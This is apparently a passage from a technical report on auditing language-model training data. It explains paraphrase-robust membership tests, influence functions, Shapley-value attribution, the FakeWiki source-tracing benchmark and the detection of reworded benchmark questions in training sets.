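| Originals | 0.68 | 0.66 | 44 |
| Paraphrases | 0.58 | 0.29 | about 230 |
| Paraphrases without facts or structure | 0.53 | 0.11 | about 1,700 |

A newspaper has enough articles for any of these, but pooling also magnifies differences unrelated to training. If the comparison articles are slightly harder to predict only because they are newer, and this shifts the result by 0.11, 1,700 articles would produce the same p-value. The weaker the true signal after paraphrase, the more closely the comparison articles have to match the suspect ones. Secret rewordings of the same articles would match very closely, but they would cancel the signal from shared content, as they do in STAMP.

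An auditor can also make the queries more like the text the developer used for training. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) describes a method that uses the suspect model's responses to find a useful way to rewrite the owner's documents. It starts with the general style and then refines the details, without trying to recover the developer's exact paraphrases. Standard membership tests consistently did better on the rewritten documents. An auditor who uses this kind of search has to run it on the comparison documents too. Otherwise, choosing the rewriting with the strongest signal could make a model appear to have trained on the collection when it hadn't.

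## Influence functions and paraphrased training documents

Most methods of training-data attribution, including influence functions, need the model's weights and the training documents. So in a dispute over whether the council article contributed to a chatbot's answer about bus fares, only the developer or an expert with access to its systems could run them. Even with that access, paraphrase causes problems, because a model can learn the same fact from several differently worded documents.

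### From a document to an output

An influence function estimates how the loss on an output would change if one training document counted slightly more. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, start from a model whose weights minimise the average loss over N training documents. Write L(d) for the loss on document d, L(q) for the loss on the output q, and ∇ for a gradient. The derivation has three steps:

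1. Give document d a small extra weight ε in the average. This adds ε∇L(d) to the gradient of the training loss. That gradient was zero at the minimum, so the old weights no longer minimise the loss.
2. Move the weights by Δ to the new minimum. The Hessian, H, is a matrix that describes how the gradient of the training loss changes as the weights move, so a small move Δ changes the gradient by HΔ. At the new minimum HΔ + ε∇L(d) = 0, which gives Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(d).
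3. Multiply this move by the gradient of the output's loss. L(q) changes by about ∇L(q)ᵀΔ = −ε∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(d).

Without the factor −ε, this is the influence score:

influence of d on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

A positive score means that extra weight on d would make the output more likely. Removing d corresponds to ε = −1/N, so it should raise the loss on the output by about the score divided by N.

The dot product of the two gradients measures whether the document and the output would move the weights in the same direction. The inverse Hessian adjusts for the rest of the training data. Suppose a model has only two weights. The output has the gradient (−0.4, −0.4), a weather report has (−0.5, 0) and the council article has (0, −0.5). Both documents have a dot product of 0.2 with the output. But many other documents depend on the first weight, so its curvature is 2, while the second weight's is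 0.1. Dividing by the curvature gives the weather report an influence of 0.1 and the council article an influence of 2.

For a model with 1.2 billion weights, the Hessian has about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ entries, which makes it far too large to compute or invert. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats each layer separately and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. Other methods replace the Hessian with the identity matrix, so the score is the dot product of the two gradients, or their cosine if the method ignores their lengths. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of this substitution as mixed. A single gradient for a model of this size takes up 4.7 gigabytes, so researchers often use only some layers or compress the gradients with random projections.

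The derivation also assumes that training reached a minimum and that the change in an example's weight is tiny. Luo and colleagues tested how well the scores predict the effects of larger changes in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They scored fine-tuning examples for their influence on a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They then deleted the 2.5 percent of examples at either end of the ranking, or doubled their weight, and retrained the models. The effects were weak and sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted.

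Replacing the responses in the same examples with refusals to answer had a much larger effect than deleting the examples, and a larger effect than replacing responses in random examples. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which training examples to change, but they did not reliably predict the effect of deleting them.

### Why a paraphrase can have a similar gradient

In a typical layer of a language model, the gradient from one token is the product of the layer's input at that position and an error signal for its output. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, use this to compare gradients cheaply. For two tokens, the dot product of the gradients is

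(input 1 · input 2) × (error 1 · error 2)

The score for two whole documents is the sum over all pairs of positions. Suppose the council article contains "by 2 percent" and a paraphrase contains "pay 2 percent more". If the model is in a similar internal state before each "2" and gives it too low a probability both times, this pair adds to the score. The pair "raise" and "pay" probably adds less, because the model has to learn a different word in each place. So a paraphrase can keep some similarity through its names and facts while losing the similarity that came from shared phrasing.

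Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. In smaller models, the most influential documents tended to share phrases with the output. In larger models, the connection was often more abstract, and documents in one language could influence output in another. But influence fell to nearly zero when a document gave the key phrases in reverse order.

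Paraphrasers often reverse the order of information in a sentence, for example by turning "The council raised bus fares" into "Bus fares rose after a council vote". A low influence score for the reordered text may be correct, because a language model learns to predict later words from earlier ones. Berglund and colleagues reported in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A".

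Kowal and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which attribution favoured similar wording over similar meaning. They think this happens partly because the query is a single output. Their method replaces the output with a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "evil". It was better than standard influence functions at finding fine-tuning data that made models misbehave. Defining such a direction for one fact about bus fares would be harder.

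### Matching paraphrases to their originals

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested whether gradients can match a paraphrase to its original. They took 988 prompt-response pairs from the fine-tuning data of a 1.2-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase both the prompts and the responses. For each paraphrase, BM25 selected five similar training examples, always including the original. Of the five, the original had the gradient with the highest cosine similarity to the paraphrase's gradient 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing.

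In a second test, the model wrote a new response to the paraphrased prompt. Accuracy fell to 21.8 percent, barely better than guessing.

The median response was 369 tokens long and the median prompt only 21, so the responses probably dominated the gradients. A paraphrased response repeats the original's content, while a new one may make different points. The original may also have had little influence on the new response. One prompt is about whether brain cells can move, which the model could have learned anywhere in its 1.3 trillion tokens of pretraining data. Hinterleitner and colleagues did not retrain the model without the original to measure its causal effect, so the 21.8 percent could mean either that the gradients failed to identify the true cause or that the original was not the cause.

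Using gradients from only a few parts of the model raised accuracy to 99.8 percent on paraphrases and about 36 percent on new responses. The researchers chose these parts for their accuracy on the same task, so the gain may be smaller on other data. BM25 also made both tests easier by first narrowing 988 examples to five.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found a similar collapse on model-written text in *DATE-LM*, their benchmark for attribution methods. They mixed 66 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones, fine-tuned a model on them, and used gradients to search for the unsafe ones. When the queries were prompts and responses from the same unsafe dataset, the best gradient method scored 0.724 on a measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1. When the queries contained the model's own unsafe responses, it scored 0.006, about the same as a random ranking. This is a serious limitation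 because attribution is usually meant to explain text that the model wrote itself.

### Two documents that teach the same fact

Suppose a developer trains a model on both the council article and a paraphrase of it, and either alone would be enough for the model to learn about the fare rise. Let U be 1 if the model learns the fact and 0 if it doesn't. Leave-one-out attribution compares U with and without a given document. Removing either one leaves U at 1, so both get a score of zero, even though removing both would reduce U to 0.

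The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, solves this problem. It adds the documents in a random order, records how much U rises when each one arrives, and averages over all possible orders:

Shapley value of d = average of [U(earlier documents and d) − U(earlier documents)]

The article gets a credit of 1 in the half of the orders where it comes before the paraphrase, and 0 in the rest. Its Shapley value is therefore ½, as is the paraphrase's. If the model also learns the vote count from the article, and the paraphrase leaves it out, the article gets half the credit for the fare and all the credit for the vote count.

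Wang and colleagues point out that the Shapley value is the only scheme that meets four conditions. A document that never changes U gets zero credit, documents with equal effects get equal credit, and all credits add up to the total. The fourth condition is that a document's credits for separate outputs add up to its credit for those outputs together.

Under these rules, if the training data contains the article and nine paraphrases of it, each version gets a tenth of the credit. A developer that paid for training data by Shapley value could therefore cut the publisher's share by 90 percent by generating those nine paraphrases. A fair payment scheme would have to treat the article and all its paraphrases as one source, which requires a record of where each text came from.

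### Measuring credit during training

Calculating exact Shapley values means retraining the model on every possible subset of the data. Wang and colleagues avoid this by adding up each document's contribution during a single training run. Whenever the model trains on document d, the simplest version of their method credits it with

learning rate × (∇L(d) · ∇L(q))

This estimates how much that training step lowered the loss on the output. A more accurate version corrects for interactions between documents in the same batch, so that similar documents share credit. If an article and its paraphrase are in different batches, the one the model trains on first may get more credit, because the model then has less to learn from the other.

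The researchers tested the method on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. They chose three training texts, from Wikipedia, CNN and a Princeton website, and had GPT-4 write versions increasingly different from the originals. They then treated each version as the model's output and ranked about 320,000 training texts by their contribution to it. The table gives the average rank of the original, where 1 is best.

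| Version used as the output | In-run Shapley | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the original text | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heavier paraphrase | 32 | 39.3 | 1.6 |
| New text on a similar topic | 141.6 | 292 | 20,917 |

All the methods found the original from an ordinary paraphrase. BM25 did best on the heavier paraphrases, which still contained most of the names and titles. One kept the names of all the members of a Malaysian band. The gradient methods had a clear advantage only when the new text was no longer a paraphrase. In the band example, that text was a story about a classical violinist who tries jazz.

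Wang and colleagues conclude that training texts can contribute to an output that does not resemble them, and that some owners should therefore receive royalties for such output. The ranks give this argument only limited support. A rank of 142 out of 320,000 is very high, but it doesn't show how large the contribution was, and about 140 other texts ranked higher. Because GPT-4 wrote the test versions, the experiment measures which texts helped GPT-2 predict them, not which texts influenced GPT-2's own writing.

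At least one of the "similar topic" versions also kept some of the original's wording. The CNN text begins with the morning after Barack Obama's election and a headline from *The New York Times*. Its counterpart opens with almost the same sentence, but about the morning after a Supreme Court decision on same-sex marriage and with a different headline from the same newspaper. With only three source texts, one such case could noticeably affect the average.

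### Many rewordings and misleading word overlap

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* introduces a test of redundancy, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT). The researchers fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents that state them. Each fact appeared in N differently worded documents, with N ranging from 1 to 50. Recall was the share of a fact's N documents that appeared in the first N results.

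As N rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK, a method that compresses gradients with random projections, and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. The researchers then added documents that were phrased like the test question but described an irrelevant function. TRAK's recall dropped to nearly zero for every N, and EK-FAC's also fell. BM25 still did well because the function's unique name appeared in both the question and the right documents.

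The paper attributes much of the problem to the loss used for the gradients. If the model gives a token probability p, then

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

where the log-odds loss is −ln[p/(1 − p)]. When p is 0.99, the usual gradient is only a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. So the better the model has learned a fact, the less the words that state it count towards a document's score. Many rewordings probably make this worse by teaching the fact more thoroughly. Averaging over the whole document then dilutes the remaining signal with irrelevant words.

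Using log-odds gradients and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one test that had 50 documents per fact and included misleading documents, the recall of a simple gradient dot product rose from 0.01 to 1.00. The gradients therefore contained enough information to find every document, and the low scores in that test came from how the method combined them.

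The log-odds gradients also helped on an existing set of real-world facts. After the researchers removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest using these gradients and retrained the model, its accuracy fell by 40 percent, compared with 8 percent for the standard version. Counting only the top tokens made less difference there. Auditors would also find it hard to decide how many tokens to count, because they have no list of true sources to check against. All the CATT questions had one-token answers, so the method may work less well for a whole paragraph of output.

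### When gradients beat word search

Jiao and colleagues compared gradients with BM25 in two tests of factual attribution. The first used FTRACE, an older benchmark in which the supporting documents often share names and phrases with the question. In the second, they altered half the training examples about each of 20 names, such as by replacing Italy with Canada. A fine-tuned model might then answer that an Italian businessman died in Canada, and the attribution method had to identify the altered examples that caused the error.

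The paper describes the second test as using paraphrase to reduce word overlap, but replacing Italy with Canada changes the meaning. One altered example is about where a cheese comes from, so it doesn't state the same fact as the answer about the businessman. The test measures how the methods perform when shared words give little help, not how they handle a faithful paraphrase.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Recall@50 measures how well a method placed the relevant examples in its first 50 results. For each method, the researchers also removed the ten highest-ranked examples (ten per name in the second test) and retrained the model. The "answers kept" columns show how often the retrained model still gave the answer in question, so a lower figure means that the method found more influential examples. Internal similarity compares the model's internal representations of two texts,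 and LESS compares gradients adjusted for the training algorithm.

| Method | FTRACE: Recall@50 | FTRACE: answers kept | Replaced names: Recall@50 | Replaced names: answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.866 | 39.3% | 0.313 | 27.3% |
| Internal similarity | 0.370 | 40.0% | 0.625 | 20.2% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.257 | not reported | 0.626 | 1.0% |
| LESS | 0.036 | 29.3% | 0.491 | 23.0% |

BM25 was much better than the gradient methods at finding the supporting documents in FTRACE, but the gradient methods did better in the test with replaced names. In that test, internal similarity had almost the same recall as the gradient cosine, but removing the examples it found affected the answers much less.

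The LESS results for FTRACE show even more clearly that support and influence differ. LESS found few of the documents that stated the facts, but removing its top-ranked examples eliminated more correct answers than removing BM25's. A method can therefore do badly at tracing sources, the task in the FakeWiki benchmark, and still find documents that affect the answer. The tables for these tests include no random removals for comparison, so retraining alone may account for some of the lost answers.

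Since paraphrases usually keep names and figures, a paraphrase of the council article would be closer to FTRACE than to the test with replaced names. An expert looking for training documents that state the fact should probably start with a word search, then use gradients and retraining to estimate which of those documents affected the answer.

### Disagreement between methods

Different attribution methods can credit different training documents. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods of four kinds, based on gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from separate models, or shared words. They tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on five tasks, ranking 1,000 random training documents each time. Rankings from different kinds of method agreed little, and those from gradients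 and embeddings were almost uncorrelated.

The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75 percent only when both methods were of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65 percent only between word matching and embeddings.

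Even two methods with the higher figures might credit different documents. The researchers fitted a separate predictor for each output, and a predictor could learn to reverse a ranking. If one method put the council article first and the other put it last, the second ranking could still be easy to predict from the first. This may help explain why plain gradients and gradients adjusted with the Hessian predicted each other well even though their full rankings had almost no correlation.

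Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. In a dispute, the parties could prevent this by agreeing on the method and its settings before anyone sees the scores. They could also retrain a smaller model without the highest-ranked documents to check whether the scores reflect a real effect.

### When the model trained only on the paraphrase

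If a developer trained on a paraphrase of the council article but not on the article itself, the article's direct contribution and Shapley value are both zero, because it isn't among the training documents. An expert can still compute the article's gradient and put it into the influence formula, but the result instead estimates the effect that adding the article to the training data now would have.

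A high score would therefore not prove that the developer used the article in any form, because a rival's independent report on the same meeting could score just as high. The article could also score low even if the developer trained on a paraphrase of it. If the paraphrase taught the model the size of the fare rise, the model gives "2" a high probability in the article. By the (1 − p) formula, that token then adds little to the article's gradient, which could lower the article's score.

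It makes more sense to use the article as the query and search the training documents for texts with similar gradients. Results from Hinterleitner et al. and Wang et al. suggest that this could find a paraphrase, but both teams used models trained on the original and searched with the paraphrase. For a fixed model, swapping the query and the training document doesn't change the cosine between their gradients. But a model trained on the paraphrase has different weights and may produce different gradients. An expert with the training documents could also simply search them for the article's names and figures.

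Once the expert has found the paraphrase, its influence score estimates only how much the paraphrase affected the output. Showing that the paraphrase came from the article requires separate evidence, such as a close comparison of the two texts or the developer's records of what its software rewrote.

With such records, the expert can measure the article's indirect contribution by comparing the model with one trained without any of the article's paraphrases, since the developer's software could not have produced them without the article. Removing the paraphrases one at a time could show no effect, because the model would still learn the same fact from the remaining versions.

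## Tracing answers to source documents in the FakeWiki benchmark

Someone who asks a chatbot about bus fares may only want to read the documents that support the answer, not to learn how much each training document changed the model's weights. The chatbot's developer can search its training data for supporting documents, most simply by looking for the answer's exact words.

### Word-for-word matching

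Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that does this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For one of these models, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. It handles each answer as follows:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data, and ignores any that is part of a longer matching stretch.
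2. It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It fetches up to ten documents that contain each stretch, choosing at random if there are more.
4. It ranks these documents with BM25, using the question and answer as the query.

Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average. The tool is fast because the researchers sorted every position in the training data in advance by the text that follows it, like entries in a dictionary.

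A match proves that the words were in the training data and shows where, which a membership test can't do, but the model may not have learned them there. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matched documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it, because a document can share a phrase with the answer and be about something else. In a test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o judged 63 percent of the top-ranked documents relevant.

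Suppose a model trained on the council article answers, "Riders will pay 2 percent more for the bus." The longest phrase this answer shares with the article is "2 percent". If any other training document contains "will pay 2 percent more", the tool keeps that longer match and leaves out the article. Even if none does, "2 percent" is so common that the article would have almost no chance of being among the ten documents chosen.

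Even small changes can cause this problem. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and other identifiers. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the true source's position) was about 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing method's. The new names broke long matches into short ones that many documents shared.

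BM25 can match words that are scattered through a passage, but its precision and recall both fell sharply after paraphrasing in the fact-tracing tests in *FASTTRACK* (2024). Its scores also don't reflect whether a passage agrees with the query. For a statement that a company's websites had more than 100 million monthly visitors, the second-ranked passage gave the figure as 95 million.

### One article and its variants

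Li and colleagues built the FakeWiki benchmark to test how well methods trace answers to their sources when shared wording is less helpful. It contains 3,537 encyclopedia articles, written by three language models, about invented people, places, events and other subjects. Since the subjects don't exist, a model shouldn't know about them from its earlier training. Each article comes with five short questions with answers of at most five words.

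The benchmark also includes three kinds of article variants. Paraphrases keep the facts but change the wording and structure. Rebuilt articles are written from the questions and answers alone, with the answers hidden in text about an unrelated subject. Decoys keep the subject and most of the original wording but delete or change whatever would answer the questions.

The table shows how this might work for an invented lighthouse and the question "What fuel did the Tessmark Lighthouse burn?"

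| Version | Text | Counts as a correct source |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The Tessmark Lighthouse, designed by Orla Venn, opened in 1887. Its lamp burned herring oil. | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Orla Venn was the architect of the Tessmark Lighthouse, which entered service in 1887 and used oil from herring for its light. | Yes |
| Rebuilt article | Violin makers in the valley let their varnish dry for nine days (some thinned it with the fat of a small silver fish). | Yes |
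| Decoy | The Tessmark Lighthouse, designed by a local architect, opened in the nineteenth century. Its lamp was visible for miles. | No |

The rebuilt article is a doubtful source because the instructions for writing it ask for the meaning of each answer but forbid any mention of the question. A reader of the violin article, for example, might learn nothing about a lighthouse. A search method is not penalized for missing the rebuilt article if it finds another valid version, but Li and colleagues also trained their ranker on such articles as if they were genuine sources.

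The researchers trained nine open models of about 1 to 8 billion parameters on the articles and variants for three passes. The training text did not include the questions. They then recorded the models' answers and used each search method to rank the whole collection. For Recall@10, any valid version of the right article in the first ten results counted as a hit.

### Plain and indirect questions

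Li and colleagues compared two methods of their own with eleven baselines, two of which measured overlap in short word sequences and nine of which used embeddings. They also altered the questions in four ways. The table gives average Recall@10 across the nine models, using the best baseline for each model and type of question. ScoringModel is the trained ranker, and SteerFuse combines text search with the model's internal states.

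| Type of question | Best baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7% | 69.2% | 77.2% |
| Many content words replaced | 39.1% | 30.5% | 44.4% |
| Framed as role-play | 42.9% | 50.1% | 62.5% |
| Preceded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 47.0% | 59.2% |
| Indirect, such as a riddle or allegory | 12.0% | 14.5% | 17.7% |

All the methods did badly on indirect questions, but some of the failures may come from the models' answers rather than the search. A model given a riddle about a lamp and some fish may reply with a reflection on the sea and never mention herring oil. The answer then lacks the fact that would link it to the lighthouse article, but the scoring still treats that article as the correct source. Li and colleagues don't report how often the models answered correctly, so readers can't tell failed answers from failed searches.

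The baselines also leave out BM25, although it beat embeddings in several tests in earlier sections. A plain question usually includes its subject's name, so BM25 could search for a rare name like "Tessmark". The two word-sequence baselines never exceeded 0.5 percent, probably because a short question and answer share very few sequences with an article of several hundred words. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a good word search would do.

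### Learning from decoys

ScoringModel uses a small neural network to turn each answer and each document into a list of 512 numbers. The score s for a pair is the cosine between the two lists, divided by 0.05. During training, the network adjusts its weights to reduce

loss = −ln[e^s(source) / (e^s(source) + sum of e^s over the wrong documents)]

Some of the wrong documents are about other subjects, some come from a search for similar texts, and some are decoys. Suppose the lighthouse article has a cosine of 0.60 with the answer, its decoy 0.55 and an article about a volcano 0.10. The scores are 12, 11 and 2, and the loss is 0.31. Without the decoy, the loss would be 0.00005, and the network would have almost nothing to learn from this example. With the decoy, the network has to learn to distinguish two texts about the same lighthouse to bring the loss down.

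That difference could be vagueness rather than the missing fact. Decoys tend to be vaguer than the originals because details were removed from them, so the ranker could learn to give any vague article a low score. The researchers tested it on articles it had not trained on, but those articles and their decoys came from the same procedure as the training data.

The ranker may also depend more on the question than on the answer. Its Recall@10 on plain questions was between 76.5 and 78.2 percent for all nine models, though models of such different sizes probably didn't answer equally well. Its most useful input for these questions was an embedding of the question and answer together. An embedding that includes the name of the lighthouse can lead to the right article even if the model's answer is wrong.

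### A gain that comes mostly from text search

SteerFuse needs no training. It averages the model's internal states as the model reads a document, and compares the result with a vector built from the tokens of the answer. The comparison gives a rough estimate of whether the document would make the model more likely to give that answer. The answer vector contains nothing from the question, so an answer like "herring oil" might match any article about fish.

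SteerFuse then combines this score with one from a text search using SBERT, a family of sentence-embedding models. When Li and colleagues tuned the mix, SBERT usually got at least three-quarters of the weight. They attribute about 96 percent of the gain from combining the two scores to SBERT. On average, the combination was only two percentage points better than the stronger score alone. The internal states helped most when the question's content words had been replaced, adding about 7.5 points.

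These figures are hard to reconcile with the baseline results. On plain questions, SteerFuse and the SBERT baseline scored within about a point of each other for five models. For the other four, SteerFuse scored 58 to 77 percent and the baseline only 29 to 41 percent. A signal that usually adds so little is unlikely to have doubled the score. The baseline may have run under different conditions for those four models, perhaps with fewer versions of each article counted as correct.

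If so, the 55.7 percent average is too low and makes the ranker's lead look too large. For the five models with consistent results, the best baseline averaged 68.7 percent and the ranker 77.1 percent, a lead of about 8 points instead of 21.5. The ranker has no lead on a stricter measure, the share of answers with a valid source in first place, where it and SBERT both averaged about 48 percent. Confusing a source with its decoy hardly lowers Recall@10, since both fit in the first ten results, but it can lower the stricter score because only one document can be ranked first.

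### Which version the model learned from

FakeWiki doesn't test whether tracing survives a paraphrase of the training text. The models' training data included both the originals and the paraphrases, and the search succeeds if it finds either. The altered questions make the search harder but leave the documents unchanged. A direct test would train a model on only the paraphrase of the lighthouse article and then search a collection containing only the original.

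As in the plagiarism contest, the collection always contains a source. A publisher searching its own archive can't assume this, because the model may have learned the fact from another newspaper. Recall@10 doesn't measure how often all ten results would be wrong in such an archive. Li and colleagues present their methods as aids for human auditors, who can read the ten documents and reject them.

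### Support and cause

An auditor who finds "herring oil" in the lighthouse article has confirmed that the article supports the answer. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, distinguish such support from evidence that a document caused the model to give the answer. A document can support an answer by matching it exactly, paraphrasing it faithfully or logically implying it. Support depends only on the answer and the document, so it holds whichever model gave the answer.

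An auditor can test whether a document caused an answer by retraining the model without it and comparing the two models' answers by wording or by meaning. Suppose a model retrained without the council article still reports a 2 percent fare rise but phrases it differently. The article then caused the original answer's wording, but the model could have learned the fact from another source.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested a model with 8 billion parameters and found a split between support and influence like the one in the FTRACE tests. BM25 was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while their gradient method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to give the answer after one more training step. The two kinds of passage overlapped more as models grew and trained on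 more text.

Retraining experiments show that a passage can support a model's answer without causing it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, each linking two names that appeared together at least ten times. The model got about 660 right. The researchers then removed the sentences that contained both names, along with many that contained only one, and retrained the model. It now got 261 of those facts wrong but still got about 400 right.

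Some of those 400 may have survived because the filter missed an unusual form of a name. A model can also guess from general patterns, for example that someone with a Polish name was born in Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues then used influence functions to look for the causes of answers that did depend on the removed text. Only 19 percent of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained both names, and another 66 percent contained just one.

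Other experiments support this. *Rewriting History* (2025) reports that adding relevant documents makes a model more likely, but not certain, to learn a fact, and that the model sometimes learns it even when they are removed. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model still gave many correct answers in Persian after the researchers had removed the Persian sentences that named both the subject and the object of each fact. A search of the remaining Persian text would have found no supporting sentences for many of those answers.

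In FakeWiki, a document's support for an answer is better evidence that the document caused the answer than it would be in real training data, because no outside text describes the Tessmark Lighthouse. A model that correctly answers "herring oil" probably learned this from some version of the article, though removing any single version might not change the answer.

Li and colleagues don't state clearly whether the models also trained on the decoys. Suppose a model trained on a decoy that changed the fuel to whale oil, and then answered "whale oil". The decoy would be the likely cause of the answer and the only document that supports it, but the benchmark would count the decoy as wrong and the original as right.

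## Auditing training data for paraphrased test questions and inherited traits

Developers also search their training data for questions from benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. If a model has trained on these questions, a high score may reflect memory instead of ability, so developers try to remove the questions from the data, which is called decontamination. Paraphrased questions are difficult to remove, even with full access to the data.

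### Filters that match words

The usual filter flags a training text if it shares a long enough sequence of words or characters with a test question. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI counted a match of 13 consecutive words as contamination for GPT-3 and a match of 50 characters for GPT-4.

One example comes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, of which she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In the reworded version, the ducks "produce" the eggs and Janet "consumes" three of them for her "morning meal". The longest sequence the two versions share is four words, such as "muffins for her friends", so a filter that looks for longer matches does not flag the reworded question. The numbers and steps are the same, so a model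 that has learned the answer to one version, $18, can probably answer the other.

Some developers still rely on word matching. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a filter for eight-word sequences and acknowledges that the filter will miss paraphrased or translated questions.

### Training on a reworded test

Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the questions of three benchmarks and checked that word matching no longer recognised them. They then fine-tuned small models on the reworded questions. The score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model rose from 28.7 to 95.3 percent on GSM8K, and from 54.8 to 85.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. These scores were similar to GPT-4's at the time. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions raised the MMLU score to 80.9 percent.

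This was an extreme case, because the MMLU models trained on almost nothing but the test, and did so 16 times. In *LMD3*, Kirchenbauer, Honke and colleagues (2024) mixed paraphrases of 1,000 MMLU questions into a fine-tuning set of about 100,000 examples and trained a smaller Llama 2 model on it twice. Accuracy on those questions still rose with the number of paraphrases, and rose further when the data also contained an exact copy. However, Kirchenbauer and colleagues thought the effect was probably too small to invalidate benchmark scores for models of that size.

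Yang and colleagues also compared ways of detecting reworded questions. For each of three MMLU subjects, they used 100 pairs containing a question and its reworded version, and 100 random pairs. The table gives F1 scores.

| Method | Algebra, reworded | Sociology, reworded | US history, reworded | All three, translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word sequences | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, English model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 | 0–0.179 |
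| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 | 0.939–1 |
| Embeddings, then GPT-4 | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 | 0.950–0.990 |

Embeddings often worked well, but no single similarity threshold suited every subject. A threshold of 0.8 was reasonable for algebra but too strict for sociology, while 0.4 would have flagged many unrelated algebra questions. The researchers' own method, in the last row, avoids this problem by using embeddings only to find the most similar training texts. GPT-4 then compares each candidate with the test question to determine whether they are the same problem.

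They used this method to search real training sets. In CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, they found reworded versions of 21 of the 164 tasks in the HumanEval programming benchmark. A developer who trains on another model's output can therefore end up training on test questions that nobody deliberately copied.

### How much recent training data contains

For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA checked its fine-tuning data against 30 benchmarks. Software selected possible matches by shared words and similar embeddings, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged them. NVIDIA removed 20,671 training samples that matched 1,808 test questions. The matched questions included a quarter of MATH-500 and about a tenth of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Eight benchmarks had no matches. The totals combine exact copies, paraphrases and other overlaps, so paraphrases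 alone may account for far fewer.

To find out what this method misses, NVIDIA altered questions from two benchmarks in 13 ways. The full method caught 93 to 97 percent of the paraphrases and 79 to 95 percent of the translations. Word matching alone caught only about a quarter of the altered questions. The judge wrongly flagged only one of 12,763 questions from other benchmarks in the same fields. But as in plagiarism search, a paraphrase that the first search misses never reaches the judge.

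Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the public training data of the Olmo 3 models, including all the fine-tuning data and 1 percent of the pretraining data. They looked for "semantic duplicates", which they define as training texts that teach a model enough to solve a particular test problem. They found at least one for every task in MBPP, a set of beginner Python exercises, and for 76 percent of problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. They ran several developers' published filters on these duplicates. No filter removed more than 6.5 percent, and together they removed 11 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 percent of the MBPP ones.

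The 76 percent figure is uncertain. The judge model accepted up to 5.5 percent of the pairs that people had marked as different, and it judged up to 500 candidates for each problem. With 500 candidates, even a 1 percent error rate would produce at least one false match for 99 percent of the problems. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many of the errors. The MBPP result is more reliable, because the judge accepted about 40 percent of the closest matches, far more than errors could explain. The search also covered so little of the pretraining data that it may have missed many real duplicates.

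Spiesberger and colleagues measured the effect on scores using 250 murder mysteries from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark with no duplicates in the data they had searched. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by retold versions of 125 of the mysteries. The table shows how many percentage points higher the second set of models scored after ten passes through the training data.

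| Model | The 125 retold mysteries | The other 125 mysteries |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
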